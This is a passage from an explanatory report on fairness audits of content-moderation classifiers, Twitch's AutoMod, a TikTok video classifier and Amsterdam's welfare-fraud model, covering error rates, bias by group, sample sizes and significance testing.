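|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 54 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen the paper prints a miss rate of 33.2%, but its stated accuracy of 70.3% implies about 54%.)

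Amazon's service was the most consistent. Google's wrongly flagged at least half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets. Every service missed far more hate in ToxiGen than in HateXplain, where the hate is explicit.

Thresholds explain part of this. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts because they scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised the 42% false positive rate on HateXplain. Perspective's documentation gave customers some advice on choosing a threshold, while the other companies left the choice to them.

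The researchers compared texts about eight groups. The worst single result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. On Civil Comments, the services from Amazon, OpenAI and Jigsaw ranked comments about LGBTQIA+ people less accurately than those about any other group.

But the order of the groups changed with the dataset. OpenAI's service scored 72% for LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments, its lowest score for any group, and 95% on HateXplain, its highest. These scores are AUCs on a mix of texts, half about the group and half from the whole dataset. An auditor with only one of these datasets could have concluded that the service worked worst, or best, for LGBTQIA+ people.

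**Swapping identity terms.** The next test changes only one word in a sentence and compares the two scores, so a difference can't come from a wrong label or from one group's texts being harder to judge. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure and gave the example of toxicity models that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless.

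Hartmann and colleagues made about 35,000 such pairs from Dixon's templates and from HateXplain, using 34 terms for marginalised groups. In every service, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most. The term "gay" had the strongest effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service was the most accurate overall on two datasets, but it also showed the strongest bias of any service in harmless sentences, against Muslim and Jewish people. OpenAI's seemed the least biased. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, which may mean that the services miss hate against this group.

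**Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.** Finally, the researchers hid words one at a time to find which ones had caused the wrong decisions, and read a sample of 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the wrongful flags were neutral sentences that merely named a group. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, made up 6% to 9%, reclaimed slurs up to 10%, and dialect, the problem in the Twitter datasets, 1% to 7%. These are shares of the errors, so finding how often a service flags counter-speech in general would require a sample of counter-speech.

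The researchers also found doubtful labels when they read the texts. They judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly wrongful flags were in fact on hateful texts, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. The false positive rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, though not by enough to make Google's acceptable.

A second audit, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025), compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups. The gaps were widest for sexual orientation. OpenAI's service looked least fair, which differs from the first audit's result. Google's looked almost as fair as random guessing, which would flag every group at about the same rate.

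The disagreement probably comes from the choice of fairness criterion. Achara and Chhabra measured demographic parity, which compares how often each group's comments are flagged, whether or not the flags are correct. They used Borkan and colleagues' data, in which 28% of comments about gay and lesbian people are toxic, compared with 23% of those about heterosexual people, so even a perfect model would show a gap. A service that flags almost everything would look fair by this measure because its flag rates would be nearly equal. The swap test is better evidence here because it holds the content constant. Achara and Chhabra also found that moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make a service look either fairer or less fair.

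### Twitch's live filter

The audits above used services that return a score. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a filter on the platform that uses it. AutoMod, a tool on the live-video site Twitch, holds back suspect chat messages, which appear only if a moderator approves them. The researchers opened their own channels, which nobody else watched, and ran three bots. One posted messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices of which messages AutoMod had held and why.

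In an audit of AutoMod, researchers posted more than 107,000 messages from four datasets, including SBIC and ToxiGen, with every discrimination filter at its strictest setting. AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages overall, and 93% and 94% on the two datasets of implicit hate. It held 16% of the harmless messages. On DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers, it held 41% of both the hateful and the harmless messages, so a held message was no more likely to be hateful than any other.

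Two smaller tests suggest why. In the first, the researchers replaced the name of each group with a slur in 110 hateful, slur-free messages that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod then caught all of them. In the second, they had a language model write harmless sentences built around 20 sensitive terms, for instance to teach or encourage. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These sentences were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see a much lower rate. Still, the two results together suggest that AutoMod reacts mainly to particular words.

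Twitch repeatedly banned the bots during testing on the live system, and the researchers needed 30 developer accounts. Some messages, mostly ones with slurs, neither appeared in the chat nor produced a notice. The researchers suspect that a separate, platform-wide list stopped these messages before they reached AutoMod, and an audit of AutoMod's model alone would have missed that list.

### Language models as moderators

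Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models and asked them to judge messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24% in the same comparison. The model that caught the most was wrong in nearly three in ten of its flags. These were small or medium-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. Live chat has to be moderated almost instantly, which limits the size of model a platform can use.

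Language models don't remove the problems that outside auditors had with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review looked at possible replacements, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models that take the moderation rule as part of their instructions. An auditor can download such a model and keep a fixed copy, but each platform writes its own instructions, so a test with one set doesn't cover the model's use with another. OpenAI's moderation service uses a single name for its latest model, and the company can change which model that name refers to.

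Tests in 2026 by Sabadin and colleagues (for Hindi) and by Törnberg (for African American English) showed that language models also treat groups unequally.

### Cutting the number of queries

Five million queries take time and money. Perspective allowed one query a second, and testing single words on it took two weeks of continuous requests. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, describe a method called BAFA that chooses its queries instead of drawing them at random. It estimates the difference in AUC between two groups:

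1. The auditor sends a small starting sample to the service and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two small models to reproduce those scores closely. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The distance between the two gaps shows how uncertain the estimate still is.
4. The auditor sends the service the texts on which the two models disagree most, then returns to step 2. The audit ends when the distance is small enough.

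If both models already agree about a text, the service's answer would add little, so BAFA leaves such texts until last.

The researchers first tried BAFA on a hate-speech model they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. To get within 0.02 of the true gap, BAFA needed 144 queries on average, while random sampling balanced by group and label needed 5,956. To get within 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452. A version that kept the two small models but drew its texts at random needed 457 queries for the 0.02 target, so most of the reduction came from the models and the rest from choosing the texts. The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. The reduction was smaller in this test, from 1,748 queries to 340 for the 0.02 target and from 212 to 148 for the 0.05 target. The true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045,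 so even the stricter target could leave an auditor unsure whether a gap existed.

BAFA reduces the number of queries an audit needs, but it still requires the correct label and the group for every text in the pool, about 50,000 in these tests, and a good deal of computing. For a single comparison the money saved is trivial, because 5,956 queries cost about $2.40 at Microsoft's price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls. The method is more useful to an auditor who wants to repeat the test after each update, for many groups and languages, or on a service that limits access. It also requires scores, so it wouldn't work on AutoMod without changes.

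Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, present ALeBi, a method for finding the largest difference in flag rates between any two of several groups. It learns only how the model's answers differ between members of different groups, without reconstructing the model. They prove an upper limit on the number of queries that grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. With ordinary random sampling, the number grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many queries instead of about twice as many. The limit also depends on how complicated the differences between groups can be, so it doesn't give a figure for any particular moderation service.

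ALeBi measures demographic parity, so it needs no correct labels, but it can't show whether the difference between groups falls on innocent people. Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who notices the audit and falsifies some answers to look fairer. A version of their method still works if the owner falsifies each part of an answer with a probability below one half. A more determined owner could defeat it. OATH's commitments and signed records are meant to expose that kind of cheating.

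### From a benchmark score to a sanction

A benchmark differs from a platform's traffic in ways that change the results. Amazon's service did best on Civil Comments, where about 92% of its flags were right. Half of the test comments were toxic, but raters marked only 8% of the full collection as toxic. At that share, the same error rates would make only about half of the flags right. For their overall figures on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues also kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the borderline posts that a moderation model is most likely to get wrong.

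These audits also group texts by the people they mention, so they can't show whether a service flags gay authors more often than other authors. An auditor would need enough posts from authors whose group is known to distinguish a real gap from chance.

A score isn't yet a penalty either, and Dixon and colleagues point out that the same bias can have opposite effects depending on how a website uses the scores. If it removes every comment above a threshold, people who write "gay" lose harmless comments. If moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those people's comments may appear sooner than others. On Twitch, a channel's moderators can release a held message, so even Shukla and colleagues' test measured what AutoMod holds, not how many people end up silenced or banned.

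Jigsaw advised customers against leaving decisions to Perspective alone, and some platforms send only uncertain cases to people. In the example with eight comments, suppose the platform removes anything above 0.75, publishes anything below 0.5 and has a person check the rest. If the reviewers are always right, neither group has errors. But both harmless comments about G wait for a reviewer, while the other harmless comments appear at once. On a busy platform, the wait could outlast the conversation. If reviewers tend to trust the score, they will reject some of those comments. An auditor who has only the scores can calculate how many harmless comments in each group would go to review, but needs the platform's records to learn how long they wait and how the reviewers decide.

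## MTikGuard: how much data a fairness test needs

When a model's error rates differ between groups, the cause may be the model or chance variation in the sample, and with few cases it is hard to tell which. Subasi and Chudziak (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* when they audited MTikGuard, a classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. University researchers in Vietnam, not TikTok, built the classifier, and Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2025) published its design and most of its data in *MTikGuard System*.

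The classifier combines a video's images with a transcript of its speech and any on-screen text, then labels it safe, adult, harmful or suicide. Subasi and Chudziak had to rebuild it because its processed training data were never released, and they used a smaller speech-recognition model than the original. They counted every label except "safe" as a flag. Of their 790 test clips, 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 were in English, and 74 had no language that software could confidently detect. They looked for differences between these groups in the model's decisions, its internal features and the text it received.

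### The decisions: twelve innocent clips

The test set had about as many clips in each of the four classes, so just 200 of the 790 were innocent and could count towards a false positive rate:

| Language | Innocent clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.86% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.70% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
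| Not detected | 12 | 2 | 16.67% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The 8-point gap between the last two rows comes from two mistakes. With one fewer, the rate for undetected clips would have been 8.3%, slightly below the rate for English.

A 95% **confidence interval** shows this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the sample. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the undetected clips, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 45%.

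A test of **statistical significance** starts from the assumption that the groups don't differ. The English and undetected groups together had 58 innocent clips, and the model wrongly flagged six of them. If those six flags fell at random, two or more would land on the 12 undetected clips 36% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which Subasi and Chudziak used, also counts results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely. Here the only such result is that none of the flags land on those 12 clips, which would happen 23% of the time. The total, 0.59, is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

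**Power** is the chance that a test will detect a real gap. If the true rates were 8.7% and 16.67%, a test with this many clips would find a significant difference only about 11% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would require the rate for undetected clips to be around 45–50%. Even the comparison between Vietnamese and English could reliably detect a gap only if the Vietnamese rate were about 27–30%, roughly three times the English rate.

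The false negative rates were 4.7% for Vietnamese, 2.1% for English and zero for undetected clips. The zero is weak evidence of a low error rate, because that group had only 62 violating clips. A model that missed nearly 5% of such clips would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 62.

### Inside the model

MTikGuard's video branch turns a clip's pictures into a list of numbers, and its text branch does the same with the text, before the model reaches a decision. Subasi and Chudziak trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the clip's language group from each list. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate for each group and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The probe scored 0.71 on the text branch's list, compared with 0.30 when the researchers shuffled the language labels. It scored 0.34 on the video branch's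 list, compared with 0.33 after shuffling, so it had learned nothing detectable about language group from the video.

The text result is unsurprising because the language labels came from the same text, and a model that processes two languages will usually represent them differently. The result doesn't show that the model disadvantages anyone because of their language.

The auditors also removed one kind of input at a time. Removing the speech or the on-screen text changed no group's error rate by more than about two points. Replacing the pictures with a blank frame eliminated the gaps between groups, but only because the model then flagged every clip. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would have concluded that the blank frame had achieved equalised odds.

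### The input: 64 word pieces

Language models split text into word pieces, which may be whole words or fragments. MTikGuard keeps only the first 64 pieces of each clip's text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip.

Subasi and Chudziak ran four tests on this stage, which raises the problem of **multiple comparisons**. Even if nothing differs between the groups, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of at least one. To account for this, they used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it.

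| Vietnamese compared with English | p-value | Multiply by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces per character | 0.0003 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Share of text kept | 0.014 | 3 | 0.042 |
| Amount of text extracted | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Whether the limit cut anything | 0.21 | 1 | 0.36 |

The difference in the share of text kept is only just significant, and that result depends on which tests the auditors corrected together. They also ran six tests on error rates, and correcting all ten tests together would have given an adjusted p-value of 0.126, which is not significant. There is no set rule for which tests to correct together, so auditors should decide before they see the results.

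The Vietnamese clips probably contained more text. At the medians, a clip that keeps 57.4% of its text has about 111 word pieces, and one that keeps 76.2% has about 84. That difference of a third is far more than the 6.9% extra word pieces per character that the software produces when it splits Vietnamese. Subasi and Chudziak blame this splitting and say that the amount of text was the same, but a p-value of 0.18 doesn't rule out a difference.

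The auditors didn't retrain the model with a higher limit, so the study doesn't show that the unequal input changed any decision. The effect was probably small, because removing all the speech or all the on-screen text barely changed the error rates, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests a version that used only video did nearly as well as the full model. The same limit could matter much more in a model that uses only text. The original system also discards text in any language other than Vietnamese or English, so it would have only the pictures for a clip in Thai.

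Testing several stages still has advantages. The comparison of how much text was kept could use all 716 Vietnamese and English clips, and it needed no correct labels, so label bias couldn't distort it. Raising a text limit is also easier than retraining a model. Subasi and Chudziak say outsiders could run their audit wherever a platform releases its logs. For the test inside the model, those logs would have to include the numbers from each branch, which the moderation services in the previous section don't return.

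### How many posts are enough

An auditor can work out the necessary sample before collecting any data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common fairness measures. For two false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, and equally large groups, the number of innocent posts needed from each group is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

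The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two rates vary from sample to sample. For rates of 5% and 10%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = 432

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, uses a slightly different formula and gives 433 for the same two rates. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires about 475.

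If one of the groups writes 2% of all posts, and nearly all its posts are innocent, a random sample has to contain 432 / 0.02 = 21,600 posts to include 432 innocent ones from that group. If a tenth of its posts break the rules, the figure rises to 24,000. The table gives the numbers for other gaps, assuming again that nearly all posts are innocent:

| False positive rates | Innocent posts per group | Random posts, if one group writes 2% |
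|---|---|---|
| 8.7% and 16.67% (the gap in the audit) | 270 | 13,500 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 21,600 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,468 | 73,400 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 115,800 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,155 | 407,750 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires a sample roughly four times the size. The formula also requires estimates of rates that nobody has measured yet, so Singh and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier audits or a small pilot study.

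An auditor who labels the whole random sample needs fewer innocent posts from the smaller group. The larger group supplies so many posts that its rate can be estimated almost exactly, so about 286 innocent posts from the smaller group are enough if that group has the 10% rate. Getting that many requires 14,300 random posts. It is still cheaper to pick out the smaller group's posts first and label equal numbers from each group. At about $3 a text, the price in the study of reclaimed slurs, labelling 864 posts would cost about $2,600, compared with about $43,000 for 14,300.

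Measuring missed violations takes an impractical number of random posts. Suppose 0.2% of posts are violations, about the prevalence Meta reports for violent and graphic content, and the auditor wants to tell a false negative rate of 5% from one of 10%. The auditor would need 10.8 million random posts to find 432 violations by a group that writes 2% of posts. Researchers therefore build test sets in which violations are common, as TikHarm's creators did for the clips in this audit, but these sets have too few innocent clips. The test set would need about 13,000 clips in the same proportions to give the comparison between undetected and English clips 80% power.

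### Many groups at once

Moderation affects groups that overlap. A Black woman under 25 belongs to three broad groups and several narrower ones, and an auditor who tests them all will find some differences by chance. Holm's correction still limits these false findings, but it does not account for the overlap, so it is stricter than necessary.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate limits on the gaps for all the groups together:

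1. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each group, they measure how far the gap in the new sample is from the gap in the original, adjusted for the group's size.
3. They record the largest of these differences.
4. They repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below.

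That value sets the margin of error for every group. Because it comes from the worst group in each round, all the limits hold at once with 95% probability, at least in large samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 cases, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87%.

Cherian and Candès use this strict standard to certify that a model performs adequately for a group. To flag possible problems, they use a weaker one, the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of wrong flags. They reason that a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. With the limit set at a tenth, they tested 6,781 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, grouped by race, sex and age, for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which a comparison by race alone would miss.

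Very small groups need different statistics because the usual formulas assume a large sample. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose between two methods by counting favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard formula. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, uses the data to update how plausible each rate is, and simulates thousands of possible gaps between the rates inside and outside the group. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

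The method also shows when a group is too small to test. If 90% of people receive an unfavourable decision, then even if every member of a group does, the group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is worse off. By the same arithmetic, if a platform flags 10% of posts and none from a particular group, an auditor needs at least 35 of that group's posts to show that the platform treats it more leniently.

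*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this method with a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A group whose interval includes zero scores zero. This avoids false alarms, but it gives the same score to a group the model treats equally and a group with too little data. All three language groups in the MTikGuard audit would score zero on false positives. An auditor using this score should list groups with too little data as unresolved.

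### Language as the group

Platforms seldom record their users' race or religion, but software can usually detect the language of a post. MTikGuard already detected language to filter text but discarded the result, so Subasi and Chudziak only had to keep it. They chose not to guess anyone's ethnicity because the guesses might be biased. Detecting the language first also allows the cheaper sampling plan, since an auditor can find posts in a rare language before paying anyone to label them.

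Language is a poor substitute for other characteristics. Grouping posts by language would put African American English and standard English in the same group and hide the differences researchers found on Twitter. Language also does not identify a person's religion. Because each language label describes a post, it may not fit the person who is suspended, who may write in several languages.

Detection fails most often where there is little text or several languages are mixed. In this audit it failed for 9.4% of the clips. Subasi and Chudziak rightly kept those clips as a separate group, since dropping them would have hidden any unequal treatment. But the "not detected" group doesn't correspond to a community, so even a proven gap would be hard to interpret.

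Clips in different languages may also differ in content. If Vietnamese clips more often contained borderline jokes, their false positive rate could be higher even if the model ignored language. A better test would be to dub the same clips into both languages and compare the model's decisions, just as auditors of text services swap one identity term for another.

### When a test finds nothing

A platform could correctly report "no significant difference between language groups" for MTikGuard, but this would tell users very little, because the results are compatible with both equal treatment and serious discrimination. Combining the intervals for undetected and English clips in a standard way shows that the rate for undetected clips could be anywhere from 9 points lower than the English rate to 37 points higher. For Vietnamese clips, the range is from 11 points lower than English to 9 points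 higher.

Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, that a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. An audit that treats a non-significant result as a pass therefore rewards a company for collecting little data. If the test has 11% power to detect a real gap of 8 points, a model with that gap has an 89% chance of passing.

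An equivalence test removes this incentive. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap is tolerable, and the model passes only if the whole interval for the gap is within that limit. A small sample produces a wide interval, so the model fails. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes such a check by a company whose software reviews requests for medical treatment. Singh and colleagues also suggest that internal auditors may prefer to start by assuming that a model is unfair.

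Suppose a model wrongly flags exactly 5% of innocent posts in each of two groups. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap between the groups' wrongful flag rates is under 2 percentage points, an auditor needs about 2,000 innocent posts from each group, using the 90% confidence interval that is conventional for such tests. If one group writes 2% of posts, finding that many from it takes a random sample of about 100,000 posts.

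A tolerance also helps when there is plenty of data. With a million innocent posts from each group, the difference between false positive rates of 5.0% and 5.1% would be statistically significant, though few people would call it discrimination. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a stated limit. It offers a strict version for formal findings against a model, and a more sensitive one that accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. The sensitive version suits a check before launch, when a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation by the platform but a missed gap leads to wrongful sanctions.

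More data doesn't correct biased labels. With a large enough sample, a model that satisfies equalised odds only on the recorded labels, like the one in the Twitter section, would pass an equivalence test almost every time.

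## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a fairness test before deployment

The city of Amsterdam was able to test Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before relying on it. The city owned the model and knew applicants' sex, age and nationality, whereas the auditors of MTikGuard had to rebuild the classifier and could group people only by a clip's language. The first version of Smart Check was biased. The corrected version passed its tests but was biased in the opposite direction in a live trial in 2023, and the city then abandoned the project.

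Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated what had happened. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out their method and figures. The Pulitzer Center also published the MIT Technology Review article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the national government's use of an algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted a fairer system. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much in benefits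 has to repay the excess.

### What the model learned from

Caseworkers read every welfare application in Amsterdam and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended its Smart Check model to take over the first reading, flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

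The training data were 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had misjudged one group more often, the model could learn this label bias, as the Twitter classifiers did. The data also covered only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

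The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), warns that leaving out sensitive features often isn't enough, and names income as another possible stand-in. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, lists income among the model's inputs. Income is hard to leave out of a welfare check because entitlement to benefits depends partly on it.

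Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. A caseworker can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

### The choice of fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
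|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people as a share of the innocent | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the second because a flag against them was more likely to be wrong.

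The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the second measure as too concerned with the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to audit, because an auditor only has to check the people the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, the auditor must also find out how many of the unflagged people were innocent.

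But the false positive share, which is the false positive rate multiplied by the innocent share of the group, makes the gap look smaller when base rates differ. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among innocent people they were 70% more likely. If the city had brought both groups to a share of 13.7%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch one. The two measures are nearly equal when almost everyone is innocent, as is probably true of ordinary applications.

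Passing any of these tests wouldn't have settled whether the model was legal. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report on methods for measuring discrimination, finds that lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far these methods overlap with the legal test.

### The first test

The team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged. As in shadow mode, these checks had no consequences for the applicants.

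People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

The city also measured how often its caseworkers had wrongly investigated people in each group, which organisations seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found more bias against vulnerable groups in the model than in the caseworkers' decisions.

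### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the team gave some past cases more influence on the model than others. An invented set of 1,000 cases shows how this works. Half of them were worth investigating, but the proportion was 40% for the 600 Western people and 65% for the 400 non-Western ones. The usual formula divides the number of cases there would be if both groups had the same proportion by the number there really are:

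| | Actual cases | Cases at equal proportions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

Amsterdam raised and lowered the same four kinds of case in the same directions.

Suppose that 100 of the Western people and 200 of the non-Western people have several registered addresses, and that within each group this is unrelated to whether a case was worth investigating. Without weights, 170 of these 300 cases (40 Western and 130 non-Western), or 57%, were worth investigating. A model that used only this feature would give them all a score of 0.57, just above Smart Check's threshold, and so flag half of the non-Western group and a sixth of the Western group. Yet the feature only indicates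 which group a person probably belongs to. With weights, the same cases count as 150 worth investigating and 150 not, so the score falls to 0.50 and the model flags none of them.

Reweighting uses nationality only during training. The finished model applies one threshold to everyone and doesn't need anyone's nationality as an input, unlike the equalised-odds adjustment for credit scores.

In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. The city had not tried to correct any other bias, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The gap widened for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city later said its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

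The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility theorems, because a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

Internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the register that the model treated groups more equally than its staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes those claims and omits the pilot's results.

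### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. A flag could now lead to an investigation, though not automatically. According to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

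The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first test and now matched those of the caseworkers.

The model also failed to do what the city had built it for. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often. Openresearch.amsterdam, a website for the city's research, instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing because it rests on counts the city calculated for them, while the website gives no figures. The comparison with caseworkers is still weak, because the model had replaced their first reading of applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each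 application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the city had no parallel results to compare.

### Why the correction may have failed

Lighthouse Reports finds it hard to say what caused the decline in performance, but thinks the threshold was too low. A rough calculation supports this. In training data where half the cases are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applicants need investigating, the starting odds are 0.075 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 for an applicant scoring right at the threshold to have a 56% chance of needing investigation. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

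The weights may also have overcorrected. In the invented example, they erase the whole difference between the groups' records. Suppose that difference was real and the model then flagged 20% of each group at random. It would be wrong about 60% of the Western people it flagged and 35% of the non-Western people it flagged, so it would wrongly flag 12% of the Western group and 7% of the non-Western group. Weaker weights could make these two shares equal, but the right strength depends on the mix of cases. Weights that balanced the groups among applicants from 2021 and 2022 could have overcorrected in 2023, much as a change in the population can invalidate a FARE certificate. Overcorrection would explain the reversal for nationality better than the one for sex, because the city hadn't tried to correct for sex.

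Chance is another possible cause. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women (11%) and 72 men (9%), so it wrongly flagged women 22% more often. If the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time. A 22% gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants or more.

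Finally, reviewers decided which flags were wrong, using a subjective label. If they were quicker to clear women or Dutch nationals, those groups would appear to have more false positives. Their decisions also had consequences in the pilot, but not in the first test. Having several reviewers judge the same sample of applications without seeing the model's result would have shown how much the verdicts depended on the reviewer.

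### The decision to stop

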